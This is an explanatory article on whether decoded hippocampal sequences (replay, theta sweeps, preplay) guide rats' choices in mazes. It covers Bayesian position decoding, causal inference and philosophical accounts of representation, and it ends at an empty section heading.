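# Decoded future paths in the hippocampus, and whether they guide choice

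## How future paths are read from the hippocampus, and what is claimed about them

Memory for events and places depends on the hippocampus, a structure on each side of the mammalian brain. People with damage to it lose much of their ability to recall their own past and find their way around, and rats with damage to it do badly in mazes. Suppose a healthy rat runs up the stem of a T-shaped maze and stops at the junction, with food at the end of one arm. Electrodes in its hippocampus record the electrical pulses, or spikes, of about a hundred cells at once. Just before the rat turns left, some of these cells fire in quick succession, and researchers can use the order of firing to work out a route from the junction to the end of the left arm.

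Some neuroscientists conclude that the rat did something close to considering the left arm and choosing it. Others think the same firing has a different function.

### Place cells and decoders

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. In a maze, one cell fires on the lower stem, another at the junction, and a third halfway down the left arm, so a run along that route activates them in that order. The fields stay in the same places from one visit to the next, but the same cells' fields are arranged differently in another room. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, a review of two decades of recordings, note that a population of place cells accurately indicates a moving animal's position. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta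 sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, used about 105 place cells per rat to recover the rat's position with a median error of 13 centimetres.

Decoding means using a fitted rule to estimate a variable from recorded activity, such as a rat's position from spikes. To fit the rule, researchers track the rat as it runs and tabulate how fast each cell fires at each spot. They then take the spikes from a short window, often about ten milliseconds, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each spot is given those spikes. Over successive windows, the most probable spots may form a path.

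When the rat stands still at the junction and cells with fields in the left arm fire, the decoder returns a position in the left arm, even though the rat is not there. This mismatch is sometimes noise. Researchers take the cells to represent a place away from the animal when the decoded positions advance smoothly along the arm, and more smoothly than in scrambled versions of the same data.

The rat's brain has no copy of the researcher's table. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that human observers tend to assume activity maps onto familiar dimensions such as space and time, but what matters for the brain is what downstream neurons can use. A decoded path therefore shows what information the firing contains, but not whether other parts of the brain extract the same path.

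Researchers who study artificial neural networks use a similar tool called a linear probe. It is a linear classifier or regression trained on a network's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. Linear probes and position decoders are both trained on recorded activity paired with known labels, and both can decode information that the network or brain never uses.

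### Replay during sharp-wave ripples

Two different patterns of hippocampal activity can be decoded as paths that the rat is not on. One occurs mostly during rest. When a rat sleeps, grooms, eats or pauses, its hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of fast oscillation, at about 150 to 250 cycles per second, on top of a slower and larger deflection of the local voltage. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues report that they last 40 to 120 milliseconds. Place cells fire much more during a ripple than in the quiet around it, often in an orderly sequence.

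Such a sequence is called replay if it decodes as a path or place that the animal is not occupying. A replay typically lasts between 100 and 300 milliseconds, and the decoded position travels about 20 times as fast as the rat did. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, describes recordings from a ten-metre track in which replay moved at a roughly constant speed, although the rats had not. A replay of the full ten metres took over half a second, too long for one ripple, so it spanned a chain of several. A sped-up copy of the run would have kept the rat's stops and starts, so Pfeiffer takes the constant speed as a sign that replay expresses what the rat has learned about the track.

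These sequences were named "replay" because researchers first saw them in sleeping rats, where they repeated paths from the preceding session. The name fits later recordings from waking animals less well. Replay can run a path in reverse, from the rat's present position back the way it came. It can also depict a different enclosure from the one the rat is in, or join pieces of separate runs into a shortcut the rat has never taken. A replay at the junction of the T-maze might therefore show the left arm, the right arm, the stem behind the rat or the box where it spent the morning, and only some of these are relevant to where it could go next.

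### Theta sweeps during movement

When the rat sets off again, the ripples give way to the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation of about 6 to 12 cycles per second, with each cycle lasting roughly an eighth of a second. A place cell fires late in the theta cycle as the rat enters the cell's field, then earlier in each successive cycle as the rat moves through it. Neuroscientists call this shift phase precession, and Drieu and Zugaro (2019) explain it in detail in *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*.

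Phase precession makes place cells with overlapping fields fire in sequence. When a rat is leaving the field of cell A, in the middle of cell B's field and just entering cell C's, A fires early in the theta cycle, B in the middle and C late. Their fields lie in the same order along the track, so the decoded position starts at or behind the rat and moves ahead of it within an eighth of a second. The next cycle repeats the sequence a little further along. This is called a theta sweep, or in many papers a theta sequence. It is unsettled how far sweeps depend on coordination between cells. Drieu and Zugaro discuss a model in which each cell keeps its own time relative to theta and the sweep follows automatically, as well as evidence that single cells precess on the first lap of a new track while sweeps do not form until the second.

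Hippocampal sweeps are short, averaging 27 centimetres in rats in an open arena, according to Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*. Covering that distance within one theta cycle requires a speed of at least a little over two metres per second, which is faster than the rat moves and slower than most replay. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* (2025), sweeps are compressed in time about tenfold relative to the run.

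The direction of the sweeps depends on the setting. On a narrow track they run ahead along the track, and before a fork they run into one arm, then the other. In the open arena, Vollan and colleagues found that sweeps alternated between left and right of the rat's head on successive cycles, and extended into places the rat had never visited and could not reach. In rats navigating to a remembered goal, Yu and colleagues found sweeps that leaned towards the goal even when the rat was moving in another direction. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026) reports left-right alternation even at a corner where the rat had only one way to go. Sweeps may therefore alternate everywhere, including at forks, where the alternation looks like the weighing of two options.

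Replay and theta sweeps are easy to confuse, partly because some authors have described the sweeps at choice points as a form of replay. Both are fast, both can extend into an arm that the rat has not entered, and a rat at a junction may produce either. Ripples are likely if the rat settles and eats, while theta may continue if it stops but stays alert, swinging its head towards one arm and then the other. Experimenters can tell the two apart from the recorded voltage, which matters because cutting short every ripple does not by itself interrupt the sweeps. The two patterns do seem to be linked, since one line of work suggests that sweeps during a run help to form the connections from which replay later arises.

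### Preplay

Preplay is a firing sequence that matches the order in which place cells later fire on a path the animal has not yet travelled. To look for it, researchers record a rat at rest, put it on a track it has never seen, note the order in which its place cells fire there, and search the resting data for that order. Dragoi and Tonegawa, whose studies Pfeiffer recounts, reported finding it more often than expected by chance, but another group looked for preplay and reported finding none.

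The disagreement is partly statistical, since a lenient test will find order in almost any data. The cells' arrangement on the new track may also resemble their arrangement on an old one, so a replay of the old track would look like a preplay of the new one. Or preplay may be real, with some hippocampal cells already linked into chains that are then used to represent a new track. Pfeiffer describes a possible compromise, in which highly active, rather imprecise cells form a fixed framework that takes part in sequences before and after the new experience, while more finely tuned cells mostly join afterwards.

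If the chains do exist beforehand, then in preplay a rat's resting activity matches a later run on a track it did not yet know existed. The rat cannot have been planning that run, so a match with a future path, in any study, is not by itself a sign of foresight.

Researchers also use "preplay" loosely. Drieu and Zugaro, for example, use it for the forward sequences that appear when a rat faces a familiar track and is about to run down it. These sequences are ordinary forward replay, so the dispute about untravelled paths does not apply to them.

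### Containing, predicting and guiding

About the rat at the junction one can make three claims, and each asks for more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is that hippocampal activity contains future-path content, meaning decoded content that corresponds to a route the animal could take or will take next. A replay that runs into the left arm qualifies even if the rat then turns right. Supporting this claim requires a sound decoder and a map of the maze, but not a record of what the rat does afterwards.

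A stronger claim is that the content predicts the choice, in the statistical sense that knowing the decoded content improves a guess about the next turn. Suppose a rat goes left on half of its trials overall, but on 65% of the trials in which the decoded path ran left. The content then modestly predicts the choice. The path need not match the turn, since rats that reliably avoided whichever arm had just appeared in their replay would be just as predictable as rats that reliably entered it. Pfeiffer describes a similar case, in which rats had received shocks at one end of a track and replay of the path into the shock zone came just before they turned round.

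The strongest claim is that the content guides the choice. This is a causal claim, meaning that if one could change the content and hold all else fixed, the choice or its probabilities would change. To show this, one would have to replace the left-arm sequence with a right-arm sequence, leave the rat's hunger, view of the maze and memories unchanged, and find that it went right more often. Habit, smell and other factors may also influence the choice, but content that only shifts the probabilities still counts as guiding it.

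Hippocampal activity that predicts a rat's choice does not necessarily guide it, because a third factor, or common cause, could produce both. A car's left indicator, for example, usually predicts a left turn. But if a mechanic crossed the wires so that the right lamp blinked instead, the car would still go left, because the driver's intention controls the lamp and the steering wheel separately. In the rat, a memory of where the food was last time could similarly trigger firing that represents the left arm of the maze by one pathway and a left turn by another.

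Hippocampal sequences might matter a good deal to the rat without influencing the turn it is about to make. Similarly, a car's turn signal is useful because it alerts other road users, although it does not steer the car.

### Planning and memory maintenance

The two leading accounts of what replay in a waking animal is for differ on that possibility. On the planning account, the hippocampus runs through one or more routes while the rat pauses, other brain areas use or evaluate those routes, and the rat acts on the result. Supporters of this account point out that forward replay tends to occur just before movement, that replay can assemble routes from parts, as a planner would have to, and that in some tasks it represents paths to the current goal more often than other paths.

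On the memory-maintenance account, replay maintains stored memories. The hippocampus learns quickly, sometimes from a single event, which makes it liable to overwrite older memories. Replaying old sequences would make them harder to overwrite. It might also help the cortex, which learns more slowly, to acquire its own version of them, a process called systems consolidation. The idea was developed mainly to explain replay during sleep, but replay could serve the same purpose when a rat pauses at a junction. If the account is right, rats should replay places that were once rewarding, or that they have not visited for some time, whether or not they are about to go there.

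*A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro, 2026) uses a computer model to show one way that memory alone could produce something that looks like a plan. As the model passes through a series of places, it associates each one with a slowly changing context, a fading blend of what came just before. At rest, a cue from the present surroundings tends to reactivate a nearby place. That place reactivates its context, which makes places that came just before or after it more likely to be reactivated next, and repeating this process produces a sequence. Rewarding and novel places form their associations faster, which gives them an advantage in later reactivation. The model can produce a path that starts where the animal is resting and runs down an arm of the maze, without estimating how much reward a route will bring or comparing options.

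Replay could support both planning and memory consolidation. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest that it serves the task while an animal is engaged and switches to consolidation when engagement lapses, perhaps within a single stop. In people, *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful, and more replay after feedback of paths that participants had recently neglected.

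Both accounts can explain a single rat that replays the left arm and then turns left. They differ in what they predict if the sequence had run into the right arm instead. If replay is part of planning, the rat would have been more likely to turn right, or at least its chance of doing so would have changed. If replay only maintains memory, the rat would still have turned left, and the replay would have affected how well it later remembered the right arm.

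## What it takes for a readable signal to guide a choice

Suppose researchers record a rat over several hundred runs of a T-maze. For each run, they note H, the arm the decoded path entered just before the rat turned, and C, the arm the rat then entered. H and C match on 86% of runs. Several causal structures would produce the same 86%, so the match alone doesn't show that the decoded path guides the choice.

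H may cause C, as in the planning account. Or a remembered goal, G, may cause both. The rat may also have already decided to go left, and that decision may have caused H, for instance because the areas preparing the movement also send signals to the hippocampus.

H comes before the turn, but the animal may have decided before H appeared. Researchers can observe only the turn, so they cannot tell from timing alone whether H preceded the decision. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) raises the same difficulty for language models, where a recording made before the output may still come after the computation has determined the answer.

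### One correlation in two worlds

In each of two hypothetical worlds, the goal is on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the rest, and H matches G in 90% of trials.

In the common-cause world, C matches G on 95% of trials, and H and C are independent given G, so among trials with the same goal, a decoded path into the wrong arm does not make a wrong turn more likely. H and C agree when both match G or both miss it, which happens on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of trials.

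In the chain world, G influences C only through H. In both worlds, the rat takes the decoded path on 86% of trials, so the path predicts its turn equally well.

If an experimenter forces H to "left" on every trial and changes nothing else, the rat in the common-cause world still turns left on 95% of left-goal trials and 5% of right-goal trials, an average of 50%. In the chain world, it turns left on 86% of trials, whatever the goal.

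In the common-cause world, the rat turns left 86% of the time when researchers observe a left-arm path, because the path is evidence that the goal was on the left. If the researchers impose the path instead, it is not evidence of where the goal was, and the rat turns left 50% of the time.

The forced path is informative because the experimenter sets it independently of everything else about the rat. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, call this randomisation and point out that it supports causal claims only about the randomised variable. In their example, a marmoset judges where a sound is coming from while an experimenter moves the sound at random and records from the animal's auditory neurons. The experimenter can conclude that the sound's position affects both the neurons and the marmoset's answers, but the link between the neurons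 and the answers is still a correlation. A T-maze experiment in which a coin toss decides which arm holds the food has the same limitation. It can show that the food's location affects H and C, but that is true in both worlds.

A real brain could mix the two structures. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a model that does. A network of 100 artificial units, representing the prefrontal cortex, moves through a small maze with a hidden reward. At each step it can either move or run a "rollout", a simulated path of up to eight moves towards the most likely location of the goal. The network then receives the simulated path and a prediction of whether it reached the goal as inputs, which change its next move. The estimated goal therefore influences the move through the simulated path, while what the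 network has already learned about the maze also influences the move directly.

In a mixed world, the strength of the correlation between H and C is a poor guide to how strongly H affects C. If a rat followed H on 30% of trials and followed G directly on the rest, H and C would match on 93% of trials, more than in the chain world. But forcing H to "left" would raise left turns only from 50% to 65%.

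In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a rollout can also guide a choice by making the network less likely to take the route it has just simulated. This happens when the rollout leads to little reward. If rats work similarly, inducing a left-arm sequence in a rat that expects no food there might reduce left turns, and the sequence would still have guided the choice.

### Comparing trials with the same goal

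Experimenters can rarely control H as cleanly as the example assumes, but if they know G, they can tell the two worlds apart from recordings alone. They take only the trials with the goal on the left and check whether the rat turned left more often when the decoded path ran left than when it ran right. In the common-cause world, the rat turns left 95% of the time in both cases. In the chain world, it turns left 86% of the time after a left-arm path and 14% after a right-arm path.

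The researchers have to look at this difference rather than the match rate. On left-goal trials in the common-cause world, H and C still match 86% of the time because both are usually "left".

The comparison also assumes that G is the only common cause. Suppose the rat is attentive on 90% of trials. On those trials it always turns towards the goal, and the decoded path matches the goal 94.4% of the time. On the other 10% it is distracted, and H and C are independent coin tosses. Over all trials, H still matches G 90% of the time and C matches G 95% of the time, and H still has no effect on C. But on left-goal trials the rat turns left 97% of the time after a left-arm path and only 75% of the time after a right-arm path, because half of the right-arm paths come from distracted trials, when the rat turns at random.

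If researchers had measured attention, they could compare trials with the same goal and the same level of attention, and the gap would disappear. They can't do this for factors they haven't measured, and a rat's motivation, fatigue and confidence are all hard to measure.

An earlier decision is a bigger problem. Suppose the food was last on the left, but the rat sometimes decides to go right, and this decision produces both a right-arm path and a right turn. H and C will then be correlated on left-goal trials, much as they are in the chain world. The same happens if the rat misremembers, since the researchers know where the food was but not where the rat thinks it was. Error trials, on which the rat enters the wrong arm, are therefore less decisive than they may seem.

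### Intersection information

Neuroscientists who study perception face a similar problem. Many features of neural firing carry information about what an animal sees or touches, but the animal may use only some of them. In *Cracking the neural code for sensory perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) propose looking for intersection information, the part of a neural signal that is both about the stimulus and reflected in the animal's behaviour.

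A signal can carry information about both a stimulus and an animal's choice even when the animal doesn't use the stimulus information to choose. In one example, an animal has to move left for a green light and right for a blue one. Two neurons both fire earlier for green than for blue, so the sum of their firing times reveals the colour. The circuit downstream cannot detect when the light came on. It can respond only to which neuron fired first, and this determines which way the animal moves. The choice therefore depends on the difference between the firing times, which is unrelated to the colour, so these neurons do not help the animal choose correctly.

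The simplest measure of intersection information is the share of trials on which the decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal chooses correctly. Researchers compare this share with the chance level, which is the decoder's success rate multiplied by the animal's.

When the remembered goal replaces the stimulus, this measure separates the two worlds. In the common-cause world, H and C both match the goal on 85.5% of trials, exactly the chance level of 0.9 × 0.95. In the chain world, C matches the goal on 78.8% of trials, so the chance level is 70.9%, but H and C both match on 77.4%. However, the measure is misleading if the rat's attention varies as above. H and C then both match the goal on 87.5% of trials, above the chance level of 85.5%, even though the decoded path still has no effect.

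More recent studies calculate intersection information in bits, from the probabilities of every combination of stimulus, neural response and choice. *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* calculates the information about the choice that the stimulus and response share, then the information about the stimulus that the choice and response share, and takes the smaller amount. *MINT*, which presents a software toolbox that includes this calculation, describes the result as the amount of sensory information that is read out to inform behaviour.

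The term "read out" is too strong. In the worked example, the formula gives about 0.42 bits in the common-cause world, where the decoded path has no effect on the choice, and only about 0.25 bits in the chain world. The common-cause score is higher because H and C both follow G so closely there. To tell the worlds apart, researchers could shuffle the values of H among trials with the same goal and recalculate the score. It would stay at about 0.42 bits in the common-cause world and drop to about 0.16 bits in the chain world. But this is another form of the same-goal comparison, and a lapse of attention or an earlier decision can make it misleading in the same way.

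Panzeri and colleagues accept that statistics alone cannot show whether a neural feature guides a choice. A feature may score well because it receives a copy of information that another feature passes on to the decision, or because it reflects a choice signal from elsewhere in the brain. If researchers record both the copy and the original, they can sometimes work out which one the decision uses, but they never record everything. Panzeri and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics to find candidate signals and intervention to test them.

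An experiment by O'Connor and colleagues (2013) shows why it is worth testing whether an animal uses a signal that researchers can read. Mice felt for a pole with their whiskers and reported its location by licking or not licking. Both the rate and the timing of spikes in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, carried information about the pole's location and the mouse's response. The experimenters then used light to make some of these neurons fire when the pole was not in the target position. The added spikes made the mice respond as though they had touched a pole there. Timing these spikes to follow the whisker movements, which made their timing more informative, had no additional effect. Researchers could therefore have predicted the response in this task from spike timing, even though the mice apparently did not use it.

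### Representation and use

Neuroscientists often say that place cells "represent" the left arm of a maze. Whether a decoder's results justify that claim depends on what representation is, and several philosophers have argued that representation depends partly on how the brain uses a signal.

Fred Dretske distinguished representation from natural information, which one thing carries about another whenever the two vary together in a lawful way. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry natural information about a tree's age even if no animal ever looks at them. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that an internal state comes to represent a condition when learning gives that state control over a movement because the state indicates the condition. On this view, a hippocampal sequence that varied with the location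 of the food but never controlled anything would carry natural information about that location without representing it.

Nicholas Shea asks for something less specific in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). In his account, representations are internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and that take part in internal processes that help the system perform a task. Natural selection, learning or a similar process must have stabilised the task, so a system does not acquire representations merely because an observer finds a use for its states.

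On Shea's account, whether firing represents a place depends on the task. In the common-cause world, left-arm firing does not help the rat choose a turn. But if the same firing strengthens the rat's memory of the left arm, as the memory-maintenance account of replay holds, it may still represent the left arm for memory. Showing that replay represents places would therefore not establish whether it guides the next choice.

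J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein (2019) reject the "decoder's dictum", their name for the common assumption in brain research that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They object that a decoder can use any statistical difference between patterns, including differences that have no effect on the rest of the brain.

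Defenders of decoding usually reply that they use only simple decoders, which pick up only what other neurons could also pick up. This does help. The retina, for example, contains enough information to identify an object, but in a form so tangled that a simple decoder fails on it and the brain needs several further stages of processing to extract it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, accepts that a simple decoder tests whether information is in a usable format, but adds that it cannot show whether the brain uses that information.

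In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns the philosophical requirements into tests for artificial networks. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural.

The information criterion requires that a network's activations carry information about the property. A network meets it if a probe trained on those activations can accurately predict the property for new inputs.

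The use criterion requires that the network use this information to perform its task. To test this, researchers alter the activations so that plausible probes predict the property with less certainty, while probes for other properties give the same results as before. The network's performance should then get worse in the expected way. For example, a network that has to continue "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about number brings both close to 50%, that is evidence that the network uses it. If the network switches to "was" instead, the researchers have probably disturbed something else.

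The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations can indicate the property incorrectly, in a way that explains mistakes. Harding imagines a network that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose researchers change the activations to indicate a noun and change nothing else. If the network then rates the sentence more favourably, the explanation was probably correct.

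All three tests apply to the T-maze. The decoded path meets the information criterion in both worlds, since H matches the goal 90% of the time. To test use, an experimenter could replace H with a sequence that stopped at the junction, favouring neither arm. In the common-cause world, the rat would still reach the goal on 95% of trials. In the chain world, its success rate would fall from about 79% to 50%, assuming it turned at random without a path to follow. To test misrepresentation, the experimenter could take left-goal trials on which the decoded path ran right and switch the path to the left. Left turns on those trials would rise from 14% to 86% in the chain world and stay at 95% in the common-cause world.

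Harding presents her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they are jointly necessary and sufficient. The misrepresentation criterion is the most disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to Harding's on information and use but drops the one on misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself.

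Even when an experiment shows that an animal uses a signal, it can remain unclear what the signal represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog, whose brain contains cells that respond to small dark moving spots and trigger a snap of the tongue. Researchers agree that the frog uses these cells, but after decades of work they still disagree about whether the cells represent food or just small moving things. Similarly, a sequence that decodes as "left arm" might influence a rat's turn because it represents the left arm, the place with food, or the route the rat took last time. A sequence induced by the experimenter could also affect the rat regardless of its content, for example by startling it.

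### Whether unused information can still be content

Some researchers think the use requirement is too strict. They say that information that is present and well organised can count as content even though nothing has used it yet. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone. The phrase does little for this person at first, but as they learn the language they come to understand it and respond to it. A theory that recognises only information in use could explain little about the phrase before that point, and so would miss part of how the person learned.

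Baker and colleagues give a similar defence of place-cell sequences that trace routes through a maze the animal has not yet experienced. Such sequences could be useful by preparing the animal for a task it may face later, even if they don't affect its current behaviour. Preplay, if it is real, may be the clearest example. It is also hard to defend in this way, because one has to explain what makes a sequence represent a particular track before the rat has seen it.

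The reply needs a limit, or almost everything will have content. A person's heart rate varies with their excitement, so on the loosest definition it represents excitement. Many who accept that a signal can have content without being used therefore still require the information to be relevant to the animal's goals and in a format its brain could use. A left-arm sequence before a turn plausibly meets both conditions.

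A common cause could produce both the hippocampal sequence and the rat's choice, without the sequence affecting the choice. In that case, someone who accepts that a representation can go unused can say that the hippocampus represents the left arm, while a follower of Dretske will deny it unless the sequence controls some behaviour. They disagree about the word "represents", but both should expect the rat to turn left on 50% of trials when an experimenter forces the sequence to the left arm.

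## What the decoding method adds to a decoded path

When a decoded path runs into the left arm, that result depends partly on the rat's cells and partly on the decoder. Researchers choose which places the decoder can return, and they make assumptions about how cells fire and how quickly a decoded position can move. These choices matter a good deal for theta sweeps at a fork, which seem to go down one arm and then the other.

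### The standard decoder

Most decoders of position use some version of this formula:

P(x | n) ∝ P(x) × ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x))

In this formula, x is a place in the maze, τ is the length of the time window in seconds, and n is the list of spike counts in that window, with nᵢ the count from cell i. The rate fᵢ(x) is the average number of spikes per second that cell i fired when the rat was at x, taken from the table researchers made while the rat was running. P(x) is the prior, the probability researchers assign to x before looking at the spikes, and P(x | n) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The symbol ∏ᵢ means multiplying over all cells, Σᵢ means adding over them, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Researchers calculate the right-hand side for every place on their map, then divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

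The formula follows from Bayes' rule if we assume that, at any given place, each cell's spike count follows a Poisson distribution around its average and cells fire independently of each other. The probability of nᵢ spikes from cell i is then (τfᵢ(x))^nᵢ × exp(−τfᵢ(x)) / nᵢ!. The factors τ^nᵢ and nᵢ! are the same for every place, so they cancel.

Suppose a decoder uses two cells and a map with only two places, the left arm and the right arm. Cell A fires at 20 Hz (20 spikes per second) in the left arm and 1 Hz in the right. Cell B does the reverse. The prior is the same for both arms. In a 20-millisecond window, A fires once and B doesn't fire. The product is 20¹ × 1⁰ = 20 for the left arm and 1¹ × 20⁰ = 1 for the right. The exponential is the same for both, because the two rates add up to 21 Hz in either arm. The odds are therefore 20 to 1 in favour of the left arm, a probability of about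 95%.

So a single spike can produce a confident answer. A second spike from A would raise the odds to 400 to 1, while one spike from each cell would leave them even. The answer also depends on the prior. If the researchers had assumed at the start that the right arm was three times as likely as the left, one spike from A would give the left arm odds of 20 to 3, or a probability of 87%.

The exponential matters when some places have less firing overall. Suppose the map also includes the stem, where each cell fires at only 1 Hz. If neither cell fires in the window, the decoder gives the stem a probability of 42% and each arm 29%, because silence is more likely on the stem.

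### Places missing from the map

The 95% in the example depends on the assumption that the cells represent one of the two arms. Suppose cell A would also fire at 20 Hz, and cell B at 1 Hz, for a spot in mid-air to the left of the stem. The rat has never been there, so the researchers have no firing rates for it and leave it off the map. If they could include it, the decoder would use the same spike from A to give the left arm 49%, the mid-air spot 49% and the right arm 2%.

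Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one, even if the spikes fit every place on the map badly. If cells A and B each fired five times in 20 milliseconds, a rate of 250 Hz, neither arm would plausibly explain the spikes, but the decoder would still give each arm a probability of 50%. Similarly, a linear probe trained only to separate nouns from verbs has to label every word as one or the other, even if it is neither.

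Researchers often narrow the map further by linearising it, which means projecting the rat's positions onto a line along the middle of the track. The stem then has no left or right side, so if the cells represented a path veering left off the stem, the decoder could only show it as a path along the stem.

### From positions to paths

To decide whether the places decoded from successive windows form a path, researchers compare the real data with shuffled versions. For a replay, they might swap the cells' place fields at random, decode the same spikes again and score how smoothly the decoded position moves. If the real event scores higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones, they count it as a path.

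A shuffle tests only whether the result depends on what was scrambled. For example, swapping place fields between cells tests whether it matters which cell fired when. It doesn't test whether the decoder's map was complete, because the decoder uses the same list of places for the shuffled data.

A state-space model adds an assumption about movement. Researchers take the posterior from the previous window, allow the position to move a little, and use the result as the new prior, instead of using the same prior for every window. Suppose the model in the two-arm example assumes a 90% chance that the represented arm stays the same from one window to the next. After one spike from A, the left arm has a probability of 95%, so its prior for the next window is 86%. If no cell fires in that window, the decoder still gives the left arm a probability of 86%. If B fires once, that probability falls to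 24%, whereas with an even prior it would have fallen to 5%.

Some decoders assume that the decoded position moves continuously from one time window to the next. This assumption is useful when spikes are sparse, since real sequences tend to move continuously, but it may also create some of the smoothness of a decoded path. Researchers can check by decoding again with a flat prior, which treats every place as equally likely in every window.

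### Sweeps that alternate between the arms

In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,756 hippocampal cells in 12 rats that had to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze, returning to the centre arm between visits. As a rat ran up the centre arm, some cells with fields in the left arm fired on every other theta cycle, and some with fields in the right arm fired on the cycles in between. The decoded position moved into one arm, then the other, switching about eight times a second.

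Earlier researchers had found firing that represented possible routes mostly when rats paused or swung their heads from side to side at a junction. Kay and colleagues found the alternation in rats running at speed with their heads still. They suggested that the hippocampus can represent several possible futures fast enough for decisions such as how to escape a predator.

The decoder used 20-millisecond windows and a state-space model. The model treated the three arms of the maze as equally spaced spokes, so that it favoured neither choice, and let the represented position move at around 25 metres per second. Because the model applied the same rule at every step, it could not have created the alternation between the two choices. The alternation also appeared with a flat prior.

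To count alternations, Kay and colleagues labelled a theta cycle "left" or "right" if the decoder gave either arm a probability above 10%, using whichever arm was more probable. A cycle could count as "left" with 11% on the left arm, 4% on the right and 85% on the centre arm. They then looked for runs of at least four cycles in strict alternation. If a coin toss decided each label, four consecutive cycles would alternate one time in eight, so some runs would occur by chance. But when Kay and colleagues shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times, only 34 of the shuffled datasets contained as much alternation as the real one.

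This is good evidence that the order is not random. However, the shuffle did not change the labels, so it couldn't test whether a cycle labelled "left" represented the left arm or something else on the left.

The sweeps did not reliably predict which arm the rat would enter. Kay and colleagues tested this with a separate decoder, trained to tell left runs from right runs using spikes from the second half of each theta cycle, when the decoded position tends to be ahead of the rat. They took this result as a sign that the sweeps' alternation between arms reflects a flexible process that the coming choice does not fully control, at least in rats still learning the task.

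The sweeps don't predict the rat's choice, but the rat could still be using them to plan. If it considered both arms equally before choosing, it would have about as many left sweeps as right ones, whichever way it turned. But the same would be true if the sweeps alternated automatically and had no bearing on the choice.

For some years the main interpretation was that the sweeps represented options. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, described a circuit that separates future routes in time by assigning them to alternating theta cycles. Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022), in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, saw the alternation as evidence that the hippocampus represents possibilities in general, not only the animal's past or expected future.

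### Sweeps into places the rat had never been

Vollan and colleagues found the left-right alternation in an open arena, where the rats had no fork ahead of them. They recorded from 16 rats searching for crumbs, with electrodes in the medial entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, and the neighbouring parasubiculum. Many cells there are grid cells, each of which fires at points that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The sweeps pointed about 24 degrees to either side of the rat's head. The direction alternated in 80% of groups of three successive sweeps, compared with 61% after shuffling.

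Six of the rats also had electrodes in the hippocampus. Hippocampal sweeps pointed to the same side as entorhinal sweeps in about 70% of the theta cycles in which both regions had one, and lagged behind them by about 19 milliseconds. Vollan and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may inherit its sweeps from the entorhinal cortex.

Vollan and colleagues also put rats on narrow raised tracks and decoded places beside the track in two ways. The first relied on grid cells keeping the same spacing relative to each other from one environment to another, so they could build the map from an earlier session in the open arena, where the rat had covered the whole floor, and use it to decode activity on the track. The second, a latent-variable model, started with the rat's real positions and repeatedly adjusted both the represented positions and the cells' maps to fit the spikes better. With both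 methods, sweeps extended past the sides of the track into empty space.

These methods worked best for the entorhinal cortex, but the latent-variable model also showed hippocampal sweeps extending beyond the walls of the open arena. The entorhinal sweeps kept alternating between left and right in darkness, in a new room and during REM sleep, when the rat had no route to choose. Vollan and colleagues therefore proposed that earlier researchers might have seen the same left-right sweeps in mazes, but projected onto the only positions their decoders could return.

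The alternation could be useful even if the animal isn't using it to compare options. Vollan and colleagues simulated an agent that always swept in the direction that overlapped least with its recent sweeps. As the agent moved in a straight line, its sweeps settled into alternating between about 33 degrees left and 33 degrees right, which suggests that alternation is an efficient way to cover the space around an animal.

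Ji, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation*, showed how a simple circuit could produce this pattern. Their model has a ring of cells that represent direction. After firing for a while, these cells respond less to the same input (firing-rate adaptation), so the activity drifts away from the direction of the rat's head. Combined with a theta rhythm, this makes the activity swing from one side of the head direction to the other. The direction cells then push the activity of model grid cells to the same side, producing position sweeps at about 25 degrees to either side on straight runs. The model receives the animal's speed and head direction but has no goals or rewards, and its cells do not compare routes.

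### How a straight sweep can look like a turn

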